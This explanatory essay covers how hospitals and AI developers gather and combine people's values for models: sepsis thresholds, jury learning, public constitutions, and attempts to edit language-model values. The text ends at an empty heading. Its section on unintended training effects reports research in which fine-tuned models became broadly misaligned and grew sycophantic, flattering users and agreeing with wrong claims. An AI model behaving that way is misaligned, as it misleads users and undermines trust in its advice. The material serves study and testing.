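### Sixty people against forty

Suppose a hospital asks 100 people what risk of sepsis should trigger treatment, and 60 say 5% while 40 say 20%. The mean is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11%, which neither group wanted. A 5% threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, while a 20% threshold implies 4 times as bad and an 11% threshold about 8 times.

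The mean also depends on whether the analyst averages the thresholds or the ratios. Averaging the ratios gives 13 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold of about 7%. Using the mean rewards exaggeration, too. If the 40 guess how the hospital will use their answers, they can say 42.5% instead of 20% and raise the mean threshold to the 20% they want.

This trick doesn't work on the median, which stays at 5% whether the 40 ask for 20% or 90%. But the median also doesn't reflect what the 40 want. If 11 of the 60 joined them in asking for 20%, the median would jump to 20% and no longer reflect what the remaining 49 want.

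Arrow's theorem often comes up at this point, and people tend to read too much into it. Its conditions, which no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can always meet, are these:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
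- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Yu and colleagues cite Arrow for the "fundamental incompatibility" of competing parties' utilities, which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem does not even apply to the 60 and the 40, because a majority vote between two thresholds meets all its conditions. Majority voting also works with more thresholds, provided that each person likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. The votes then never form a cycle, as those of the boy, the doctor and the insurer did, and the median threshold beats every other. The theorem also does not cover methods that use the strength of people's preferences, such as adding up utilities, although these require someone to compare one person's loss with another's.

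The hospital therefore can't use mathematics as an excuse for ignoring 40 people. Majority voting gives a clear answer, but the 40 can reasonably complain that it takes no account of them.

If each patient can have a separate threshold, nobody has to combine the answers. If one alarm must serve everyone, the hospital can also ask what compromise each group would accept. Yu and colleagues describe a structured way to hold this discussion, the nominal group technique, in which participants write down their views alone, share and discuss them, and then vote. Writing first makes it harder for a few confident speakers to sway the rest. The discussion may reveal compromises that could not be calculated from the original answers. For example, both groups might accept 11%, or the 40 might accept 5% if nurses checked each alarm before starting treatment.

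### Choosing a jury

Developers often settle disagreements among labellers by majority vote without drawing attention to it. To build a filter for toxic comments, they pay several people to label each comment, then train the filter on the majority's labels. Yet Gordon and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that when a comment is classed as toxic, more than a third of labellers disagree on average. In their system, developers explicitly set whose judgements count.

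The system learns to predict how each labeller in the dataset would rate a new comment. The person running the filter then chooses the makeup of a jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system draws labellers who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. Because a different draw might give a different verdict, it repeats the process with 100 juries and takes the median. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision.

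Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries of 12, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high on the juries as among the original labellers, who were 74% White, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of labellers disagreed more often about the comments whose classification changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

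The choice of jury members can change the result. A jury of 12 that mirrored the hospital's 100 people would have seven members who want a 5% threshold and five who want 20%. Replacing two of the seven with people who want 20% would reverse the majority.

The system does not decide who should be on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that people can object to it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes a juror on improper grounds. The comparison is limited because real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, whereas the system predicts how its jurors would respond, and those people may never learn that they served.

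### Voting through a model

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people build models that would vote on their behalf. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often choosing whichever was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

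The 23 participants in *WeBuildAI* were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last delivery. A model learned from each person's answers how much weight they gave to each fact. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. When they chose which version represented them better, ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. One of the five kept his rule even though it matched 76% of his later answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case choices.

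For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. With m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the voting power. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked recipients and makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the dispatchers had, and no less efficiently.

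The Borda rule breaks Arrow's condition that the collective ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. Suppose three models rank pantry A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B receives the food. If C closes, A beats B by three votes to two. The food now goes to A, although every model still ranks A and B in the same order as before. This hardly matters for one carload of bread, since there will be another tomorrow, but a hospital that allocated intensive-care beds this way would find the result harder to explain to a patient.

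The clients who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that employees of recipient organisations represented them because the clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Those reasons are understandable, but they would also exclude most patients, who have never heard of the model that scores them.

Language models have since changed how researchers build stand-ins for people. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) describes agents that answer on someone's behalf after reading a personal description or an interview transcript, without needing dozens of paired comparisons. Mitchell Gordon, first author of *Jury Learning*, later worked on OpenAI's project to gather public views on how its models should behave.

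### What gives a hospital the authority to decide?

A well-run survey or vote does not by itself give anyone the right to impose its result. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what would make an American health insurer's limits on coverage acceptable to the people who lose out. They didn't expect everyone to agree on principles for rationing care, so they set conditions for the process instead. They called these conditions accountability for reasonableness:

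- Publicity: the organisation makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept that the reasons bear on meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

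In the edited sepsis model for children, the physician raised the scores for very low blood pressure because a missed case is worse than a false alarm. To meet the publicity condition, a hospital that adopts this model would have to tell parents and staff about the edit and the reason for it. A note in the editing tool's history panel would not be enough, since parents cannot see it. The hospital should also state its weights in plain figures, for example that at its 5% threshold it accepts treating 19 healthy children for each sick one.

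Parents who disagree about needless treatment can still accept that the danger of sepsis, the drugs' side effects and the number of nurses on duty are relevant. They would not accept protecting the hospital from lawsuits as a reason to raise the scores. A relevant reason must also explain the specific edit, and a general preference for false alarms does not explain why only children with low readings get higher scores. A nurse or parent who saw the reason in writing could point this out.

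Appeals are more difficult because doctors have to treat sepsis within hours, so a family cannot wait for a committee. The clinician can override the score at the bedside, but an appeal has to be against the edit, and it will usually come too late to help the child who prompted it. Nurses and doctors who respond to the alarms may be in a better position to appeal. Suppose that over a year, 200 children reach the threshold only because of the edit, and two of them have sepsis. That is 1%, well below the 5% at which the hospital thinks treatment worthwhile, so it ought to reconsider the edit.

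Enforcement requires that someone other than the editor be able to reverse the edit. A hospital safety committee could do this, though parents might trust a regulator or another outside body more.

A hospital could meet all four conditions without asking any patients what they want. The conditions also don't settle whether the threshold should be 5% or 20%, since both groups have relevant reasons. But they do give the 40 people an explanation of why they lost and a way to reopen the question. A survey is still useful because the committee might not otherwise know that these 40 people exist.

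### What developers have asked the public

Companies that build general-purpose language models have made the largest efforts to gather value inputs. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow in training. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round.

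| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What came of it | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Proposed principles and voted on them | An experimental model | The researchers |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Ranked answers and explained their choices | Some changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
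| CoVal, 2026 | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people for a follow-up test | Wrote and rated criteria for good answers | A public dataset | The researchers |

The public constitution had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Participants in that exercise used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The software sorted them into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose the larger group makes up 65% of participants. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with one statement,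 and 78% and 76% agree with another, the first has more support overall, at 79% against 77%. But the second ranks higher, because its consensus score is 0.78 × 0.76, or about 0.59, while the first scores 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48.

The cutoff for inclusion was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of about 85% of both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5% of the people in each group reject a statement and everyone else supports it, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and the statement is included.

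Consensus scoring also leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. If the 60 and the 40 were the two groups, each threshold would have full support in one group and none in the other, so both would score zero. A constitution made this way can include principles such as honesty and clarity, but it can't be used to decide where to set an alarm threshold.

The researchers' choices also shaped the result. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, supplied 21 opening statements, and cut 1,127 submissions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not meet. They took the top 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95. Huang and colleagues discuss these choices and have published the data, so others can test different choices.

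About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and tended to describe what a model should do more than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did equally well in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Setting a decision threshold involves such a conflict, between avoiding missed cases and avoiding needless treatment.

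OpenAI used pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier version of its Model Spec, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced. In a later study, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts without being asked to read the Spec, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support than it seems because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

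The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned them into proposed changes, some drafted by hand and some by a model, and sent the proposals to internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people.

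OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants judged one conversation at a time and could not see what might happen if a campaign sent tailored messages to millions of voters. But it could have explained this risk to them and asked them again. It did not check the final proposals with them, which it lists as a limitation of the work.

CoVal looks at the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated criteria for each answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including many that conflict. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted it to stay neutral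 and non-judgmental. The core version leaves out both criteria and keeps a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype, and two other points that nearly anyone who objects to the request could accept.

Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In their follow-up test with 982 people, the higher-scoring answer in a pair matched the crowd's overall preference about 75% of the time. It matched a given person's preference only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who trains a model on such scores will satisfy the crowd's overall preference better than the preferences of many people in it.

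Of Daniels and Sabin's standards, these exercises best meet the one for publicity, since the researchers released data and explained their methods. Participants had no formal way to appeal, and no outside body could require either company to act on the results. The people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 gave advice while the company kept control, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

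### Participation for show

An organisation can ask for people's views mainly to look as though it listens. Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned of this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). In Fell's summary, people may contribute without knowing it, or give an occasional opinion on a general product, and the product then looks participatory although they gain little. Clinicians whose corrected notes train a vendor's next model without their knowledge fit this description. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) adds that practitioners use the word "participation" for very different activities, with no shared principles for holding them to account.

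One check is to ask the organisation for a change it made because of people's input and a request it refused, with its reasons. OpenAI can give examples of both. A hospital that surveys its patients and then keeps the vendor's default threshold may have good reasons, but it should have to state them.

The timing of participation also matters. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that people often recognise their values only when a model violates them, so a survey before deployment will miss some. They asked 12 researchers who use language models in their work to keep a diary of answers that seemed wrong or inappropriate. The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours to discuss what had been at stake and design ways of responding.

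Many complaints were about plain errors, such as invented sources, but others involved values that a questionnaire would probably miss. One participant asked how to handle distress among the people in a study, and the model suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's focus on lived experience. Another asked broadly about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Participants proposed controls such as a map showing which countries an answer drew on and sliders for trading one value against another. Some preferred to stop using the model for certain tasks, and one had no interest in learning to write better prompts.

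Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through personal academic networks, and nobody built or tested the controls, so the study shows what some users want, not whether the controls would work. The participants were users, comparable to clinicians rather than patients. A patient rarely sees the model's output, so has little chance to notice a problem. If a hospital gathers value inputs only from people who use the model, it will collect more and more of the editors' values.

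Taking part can also make people trust a system more than they should. Fell recruited 12 people in Britain to help design agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 used survey answers to write a description of each person, who then corrected it in an interview that lasted about an hour. The agent then answered three test questions, and if it got the person's views badly wrong, they refined the description together and tried again. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

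Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. In the new scenarios, however, some agents took the same side as their person almost every time, and others almost never did. Agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and the agents resembled one another much more than the people did. When a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric-car charging at times of low renewable power, the agent was always the one in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid.

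A participant could not have noticed this pattern from one agent. Several participants also preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds to match it. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes, including that people like things they helped make and readily see themselves in flattering general descriptions.

The evidence for this is limited. Besides the small sample, the study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from participation. Participants gave their ratings without seeing how their agents had done on the new scenarios. Because few people have firm views on energy tariffs, some of the mismatches may reflect people changing their answers. Likewise, a patient choosing a threshold for a disease they first heard of that morning is unlikely to have a settled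 preference, and may accept whatever a well-written profile attributes to them.

Fell suggests telling people where an agent is untested, or limiting it to areas where it has matched their choices. A hospital that builds risk profiles from patient questionnaires could similarly test each profile on a few decisions the questionnaire did not cover, show the patient where the profile's predictions differ from their own choices, and leave those decisions to the patient and the doctor.

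## Does a language model take on the values its editor intends?

A hospital may know which values it wants a language model to follow, but it can't be sure that an edit will make the model follow them. With a generalized additive model, the editor can see exactly whose scores an edit changes and by how much. With a language model, the editor supplies corrected notes, sample judgements or a written instruction, and can then only read some of the model's answers. The wording of an answer can reflect the editor's values while the recommendation stays the same, and a change that looks right in the cases the editor tried may weaken or go too far in others.

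### Training on corrected drafts

Corrected notes from real products are not public, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models read patients' earlier notes and drafted the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. GPT-5.5 then rewrote each draft twice, first to match the clinical content of the summary that a clinician had actually written for that patient, and then to match its style. A separate GPT-5.5 prompt split the changes into single edits, each with one purpose, and labelled them. The researchers could then undo one kind of edit, such as additions with no support in the earlier notes, and fine-tune the small models on whatever text was left. (Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the parameters of an existing model.)

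No clinician edited these drafts. To check that the simulated edits were believable, the researchers showed 25 of them to nurse practitioners, with three reviewing each edit. A majority judged each of the 25 edits reasonable. They also found that 21 agreed with the clinician's own summary and that the other four did not change the clinical content. This is reassuring, but even if about 11% of all the edits were unreasonable, a sample of 25 could still contain none. The nurse practitioners also did not judge whether a clinician at the end of a shift would bother to make each change.

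Training on unfiltered corrections could make a model's summaries much less accurate. After one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained this way, its score for sharing clinical terms with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its accuracy rating fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and found the untrained model's version better supported in eight. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one in nine of the ten.

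### Which corrections reveal a value?

Most corrections reveal little about a clinician's values. Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" adds a fact, and turning a paragraph into bullet points is a matter of taste. Values are most likely to appear in what Jeong and colleagues call a confidence-level adjustment. Suppose a clinician changes a draft's diagnosis of sepsis to "treated for possible sepsis". The clinician may think it worse to put a false diagnosis on the record than to leave a true one in doubt. But the change might also be purely factual, if a blood test had come back negative. Deletions are just as ambiguous. A clinician who removes a mention of past drinking may consider it irrelevant, or may want to protect the patient from the next doctor's prejudice.

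Changes in confidence made up about 1% of the simulated operations. This figure does not estimate how often real clinicians make such changes, but if they are also rare in practice, a model trained on corrections will get mostly changes to facts and formatting.

The filter for "personal" edits may remove many of the remaining values. GPT-5.5's prompt for labeling edits gives "different thresholds for including certain information" as a sign of a personal edit, and the guide for the nurse practitioners mentions hedging language. Thresholds and hedging can both reflect a view about which mistakes matter. A value that most clinicians share counts as "global" and passes through the filter, even if patients reject it.

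The labels are also unreliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in 13 of 25 cases, about as often as random guessing would. It had labelled 13 of the edits global and 12 personal. Agreement might be higher on a typical set, since the researchers deliberately included many unusual edits, but the nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25.

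An earlier approach lets the clinician see the system's guess about their reasons. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) did not change the model's parameters. After each substantial correction, their system has a language model describe in words the preference that would explain it, and stores the description. For later documents, the system retrieves the descriptions stored for similar ones, combines them and adds them to the prompt. A doctor using such a system could read "prefers not to record a diagnosis before tests confirm it" and delete the line if it was wrong. In tests on summaries and emails, the system needed less correction than the alternatives. However, GPT-4 played the user, and the preferences were mostly stylistic, such as bullet points or a casual tone, so the tests don't show whether the system could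 infer a clinician's view about false diagnoses.

### Copying one expert's judgement

An editor can also give a model examples of an expert's judgments and have it imitate them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, give the same scores as each expert. They compared fine-tuning with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected parameters directly and is designed to preserve the model's other knowledge.

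The unmodified model matched an expert's exact score 16% of the time on average. Direct editing raised this to 29% and fine-tuning to 33%. Editing did slightly better than fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but fine-tuning sometimes did much better than editing, as with one expert for whom it reached 46% compared with 20%. The two methods appear to have been tested on different numbers of proposals (one expert's percentages would fit 19 right out of 60 and 26 out of 84), so the small differences mean little.

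Methods like AlphaEdit were developed to correct facts, such as who holds an office, which a model may store in a small, identifiable part of its parameters, whereas a way of judging proposals may not be stored in any one place. The researchers also supplied the experts' own accounts of their criteria, expecting this to help, but it lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points. The paper suggests that much of an expert's judgement is hard to put into words, and that the experts may have been rationalising, since they described their criteria only after scoring. A hospital that asks a senior physician to write down how they weigh risks should therefore check the answer against the physician's actual decisions.

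Editing helped most with technical validity, where the best average accuracy was 45%, up from 18%. It rose from 1% to 7% for innovativeness and from 4% to 9% for whether a product met a real need. The paper attributes the weaker results on these two qualities to the outside knowledge and value judgements they require. The experiment cannot separate the effects of knowledge and values, because a model without knowledge of rival products will misjudge innovation whatever its values.

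The experts' own scores also changed. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, so even a perfect copy of their first scores would have matched the second set only that often. This makes the edited model's 33% match rate look less poor, although the experts' percentages could have come from a sample as small as eight. But the experts' scores never changed by more than one point, while the edited model missed by two points or more 42% of the time, so changes of mind explain only some of its errors.

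The improvement also depended on which single example the researchers used, with one edit raising average accuracy by between 2.5 and 8 points. Whoever picks the cases a model learns from therefore has some influence over the values it learns, even when an expert supplies every verdict. None of this research was in medicine, and a larger model might copy experts better.

### Telling a model what the patient values

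Written instructions require no training. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four models respond when a patient's values appear in the prompt. The two test cases came from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was receiving chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", for a total of 104 trials. The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5.

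In every usable trial with a stated preference, the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values. To measure how far the recommendation moved, Basu divided the change in the aggressiveness score by 4, the largest change the scale allows.

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Mean shift (0 to 1) | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 statements |
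| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

A shift of 0.13 to 0.27, or about half a point to just over one point, is larger than it looks because no sensible model could come close to 1. Four of the 12 statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, give no reason to make treatment more or less aggressive. Of the other eight, four are reasons for a higher score and four for a lower one. A model that starts at 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one, so going to the end of the scale every time would give shifts of 0.75 and 0.25. With no movement on the four neutral statements, the average over all 12 would be 0.33, whatever the starting score. The comparison is rough because some of the movement Basu measured came from the neutral statements, but the models moved a larger share of the possible distance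 than the index suggests. It is also unclear whether they should have moved further, since the medical facts may have ruled out the extremes.

The 100% acknowledgement rate is also uninformative, because Basu's prompt instructed the models to work stated preferences into their reasoning and to fill in a field recording whether they had. When patients put quality of life first, Gemini 3 Pro reported that this had influenced its recommendation, yet its score stayed at 2 in both cases. Its default may already have been gentle enough for these patients, but a doctor who reads that the model took the patient's wishes into account can't tell whether those wishes changed the recommendation. The balanced explanations in VALUEPRISM similarly gave little sign of a model's priorities.

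The models' default recommendations may matter more to patients than how much the models respond to stated preferences. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation for the patient with chest discomfort at 4, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs at 2. A hospital that switches models could change its default treatment advice without anyone editing a value.

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the chest case. Asking it to list the patient's values before recommending anything slightly reduced the average shift. When it had to score each option against several criteria, the shift rose from 0.17 to 0.23 and the model got one more of the eight statements right. None of the differences was statistically significant. Basu used only two cases, ran each prompt once and had no clinician check the models' ratings of themselves. Basu describes the study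 as a pilot and plans a larger version with clinicians as judges.

### When the user pulls the other way

A hospital's standing instruction may conflict with what a user wants. Developers have rules about whose instructions should take priority, but these rules do not guarantee how a model behaves ten turns into a conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and another model playing the user. In some, both pushed towards the same value. In others, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user argued for its opposite. The opposing pairs were security and self-direction, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power (pursuing one's own advantage).

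The researchers tested three open models and four ways of steering them. Two used written instructions, either fixed or with reminders when the assistant drifted. The other two added a set of numbers to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. To measure the results, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to estimate how strongly each value is present.

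Without steering, all three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the average score fell on the side the model already favoured in 39 of 48 comparisons, and it made little difference which of them was pushing towards that side. These 39 comparisons include conversations in which the opposing push moved the score a long way without taking it past zero, which is the average of the probe's training texts rather than a natural point of neutrality. The result therefore shows that a model's existing leanings are hard to reverse, although pushing against them can still move the score a long way.

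Averages also hide how quickly an instruction can lose its effect. The researchers instructed Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. It scored 2.1 on its first answer and between 0.1 and 0.4 on every later one. In another test, both the instruction and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards power. The model moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back. By the seventh turn it favoured universalism again, although nobody in the conversation had argued for universalism.

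Changing the activations kept the models to the chosen value for longer than written instructions did, but pushing the activations in certain directions made the text degenerate into repetition, which a clinician would notice at once. When the written instructions failed, the problem was harder to notice because the answers stayed fluent while the value they reflected changed.

A hospital that tests an instruction with single questions could miss that its effect fades over a conversation. If it tells a model to put a patient's comfort before a longer life, it should check the answer to the fifth follow-up question as well as the first. It should also test the opposite instruction, since the model may already have favoured comfort. Liscio and colleagues used simulated users and did not check the probe against human judgement, so it is unknown how fast an instruction fades with real patients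 or doctors.

### Changes far from the trained task

Training can also change behaviour that the editor did not mean to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned, behaving badly on questions unrelated to code. This effect is usually called *emergent misalignment*. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) gives a harmless example in which a model trained on outdated bird names began to behave in other ways as if it belonged to the 19th century.

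One common explanation is that the examples fit more than one lesson. A model trained on old bird names could learn to use old names for birds or to imitate someone living in the 19th century, and the training doesn't determine which. Corrections from a cautious doctor could also teach a model either to avoid stating a diagnosis until tests confirm it or to sound unsure about everything, which would be dangerous in a note about a known penicillin allergy.

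Well-intended training can still have unintended effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them flatter users more and raised their error rates substantially. To measure side effects systematically, Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, using 49 of the values in Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how each round of training changed the models' choices on 66 values. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acted on some other value in 60% of test cases before training and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the possible 40 points. A fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

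Reading the descriptions of the values would barely help an editor predict these effects, because the similarity of two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the values rose and fell together. Comparing the model's activations as it applied each value predicted the effects better, with a correlation of 0.45. This comparison could help an editor decide which side effects to look for, but it is much too weak a predictor to replace checking for them.

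The amount of spread follows a pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers there and in other fields, such as home repairs. They converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). The results fell close to a straight line:

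probit(rate elsewhere) = α + β × probit(rate in the trained field)

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 (both invented). If 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, the other field's probit is 0.3, which corresponds to a rate of 62%. If gentler training reduces the medical rate to 50%, the other rate falls to 31%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the usual training settings mostly moved models along the line in this way. These settings reduced the spread to other fields because the model had learned less of the behaviour, which doesn't help an editor who wants that behaviour in the field the model was trained on.

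Adjusting only the last few layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other fields. This did not work for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, which appeared in other fields at nearly the same rate as in the trained one. Doctors who consistently reward a model for agreeing with them about medicine may therefore end up with one that also agrees with users about other subjects. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports some success with preserving the model's default behaviour during training.

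Researchers still disagree about how robust these effects are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same training on insecure code made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, whereas most clinicians' corrections are presumably sound. The evidence justifies testing for side effects, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

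### What to test before release

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its note-drafting model on a senior doctor's corrections to make it slower to record an unconfirmed diagnosis. The hospital should first check that the model still states confirmed diagnoses plainly. It should then try tasks outside the training, such as listing allergies and doses or answering a patient's message. Because sycophancy spreads easily, someone should also insist on a wrong dose and see whether the model agrees.

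The hospital should not combine the results into a single score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and shows that two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour can be misaligned in quite different ways. It also compares models with benign controls. The hospital's control would be another copy of the model, trained on similar notes without the changes in confidence. It needs one because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless, as *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes. If both copies become less careful about doses, the cause is the training process rather than the doctor's caution. The same training can affect different versions of a model differently, so the hospital needs to repeat the tests when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

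Even if 300 varied test notes contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same reasoning that applied to the 25 simulated edits. In a hospital that drafts 2,000 notes a week, that would mean 20 notes with serious failures, so staff need to keep checking samples after the model's release, especially of the kinds of note that the senior doctor never corrected.

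## Should every deployment reflect the same values?

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to predict which emergency patients have a serious infection. Hospital A treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%, while hospital B treats only those whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A patient with a predicted risk of 7% gets treatment at A but goes home from B.

By the threshold formula, treating this patient is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 93/7 (about 13) times as bad as a needless treatment. Hospital A's threshold implies a ratio of 19 and hospital B's a ratio of 9, so A treats the patient and B does not, each acting on its own values.

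Whether the patient has a fair complaint against B depends on why B uses 10%. If B asked its patients and found that they mind the drug's side effects more than A's patients do, the difference respects local values. If B has too few nurses to watch more patients, the difference reflects scarcity. The difference could also be purely factual. Suppose the model's odds for B's patients are twice the true odds, perhaps because a common local illness affects the same blood test. A score of 10% at B then means a true risk of about 5%, so the two hospitals treat at the same risk. Forcing both to use 5% would make B treat at a lower true risk than A.

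B may also have kept the vendor's default, or let one physician choose. In the Nova Scotia study of blood thinners, replacing an average physician with one who was one standard deviation more cautious about bleeding would have raised a 5% threshold to about 12%. So the gap between A and B could come entirely from which physician each hospital asked. A patient whom B sends home for that reason could reasonably call the decision arbitrary.

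### The case for consistency

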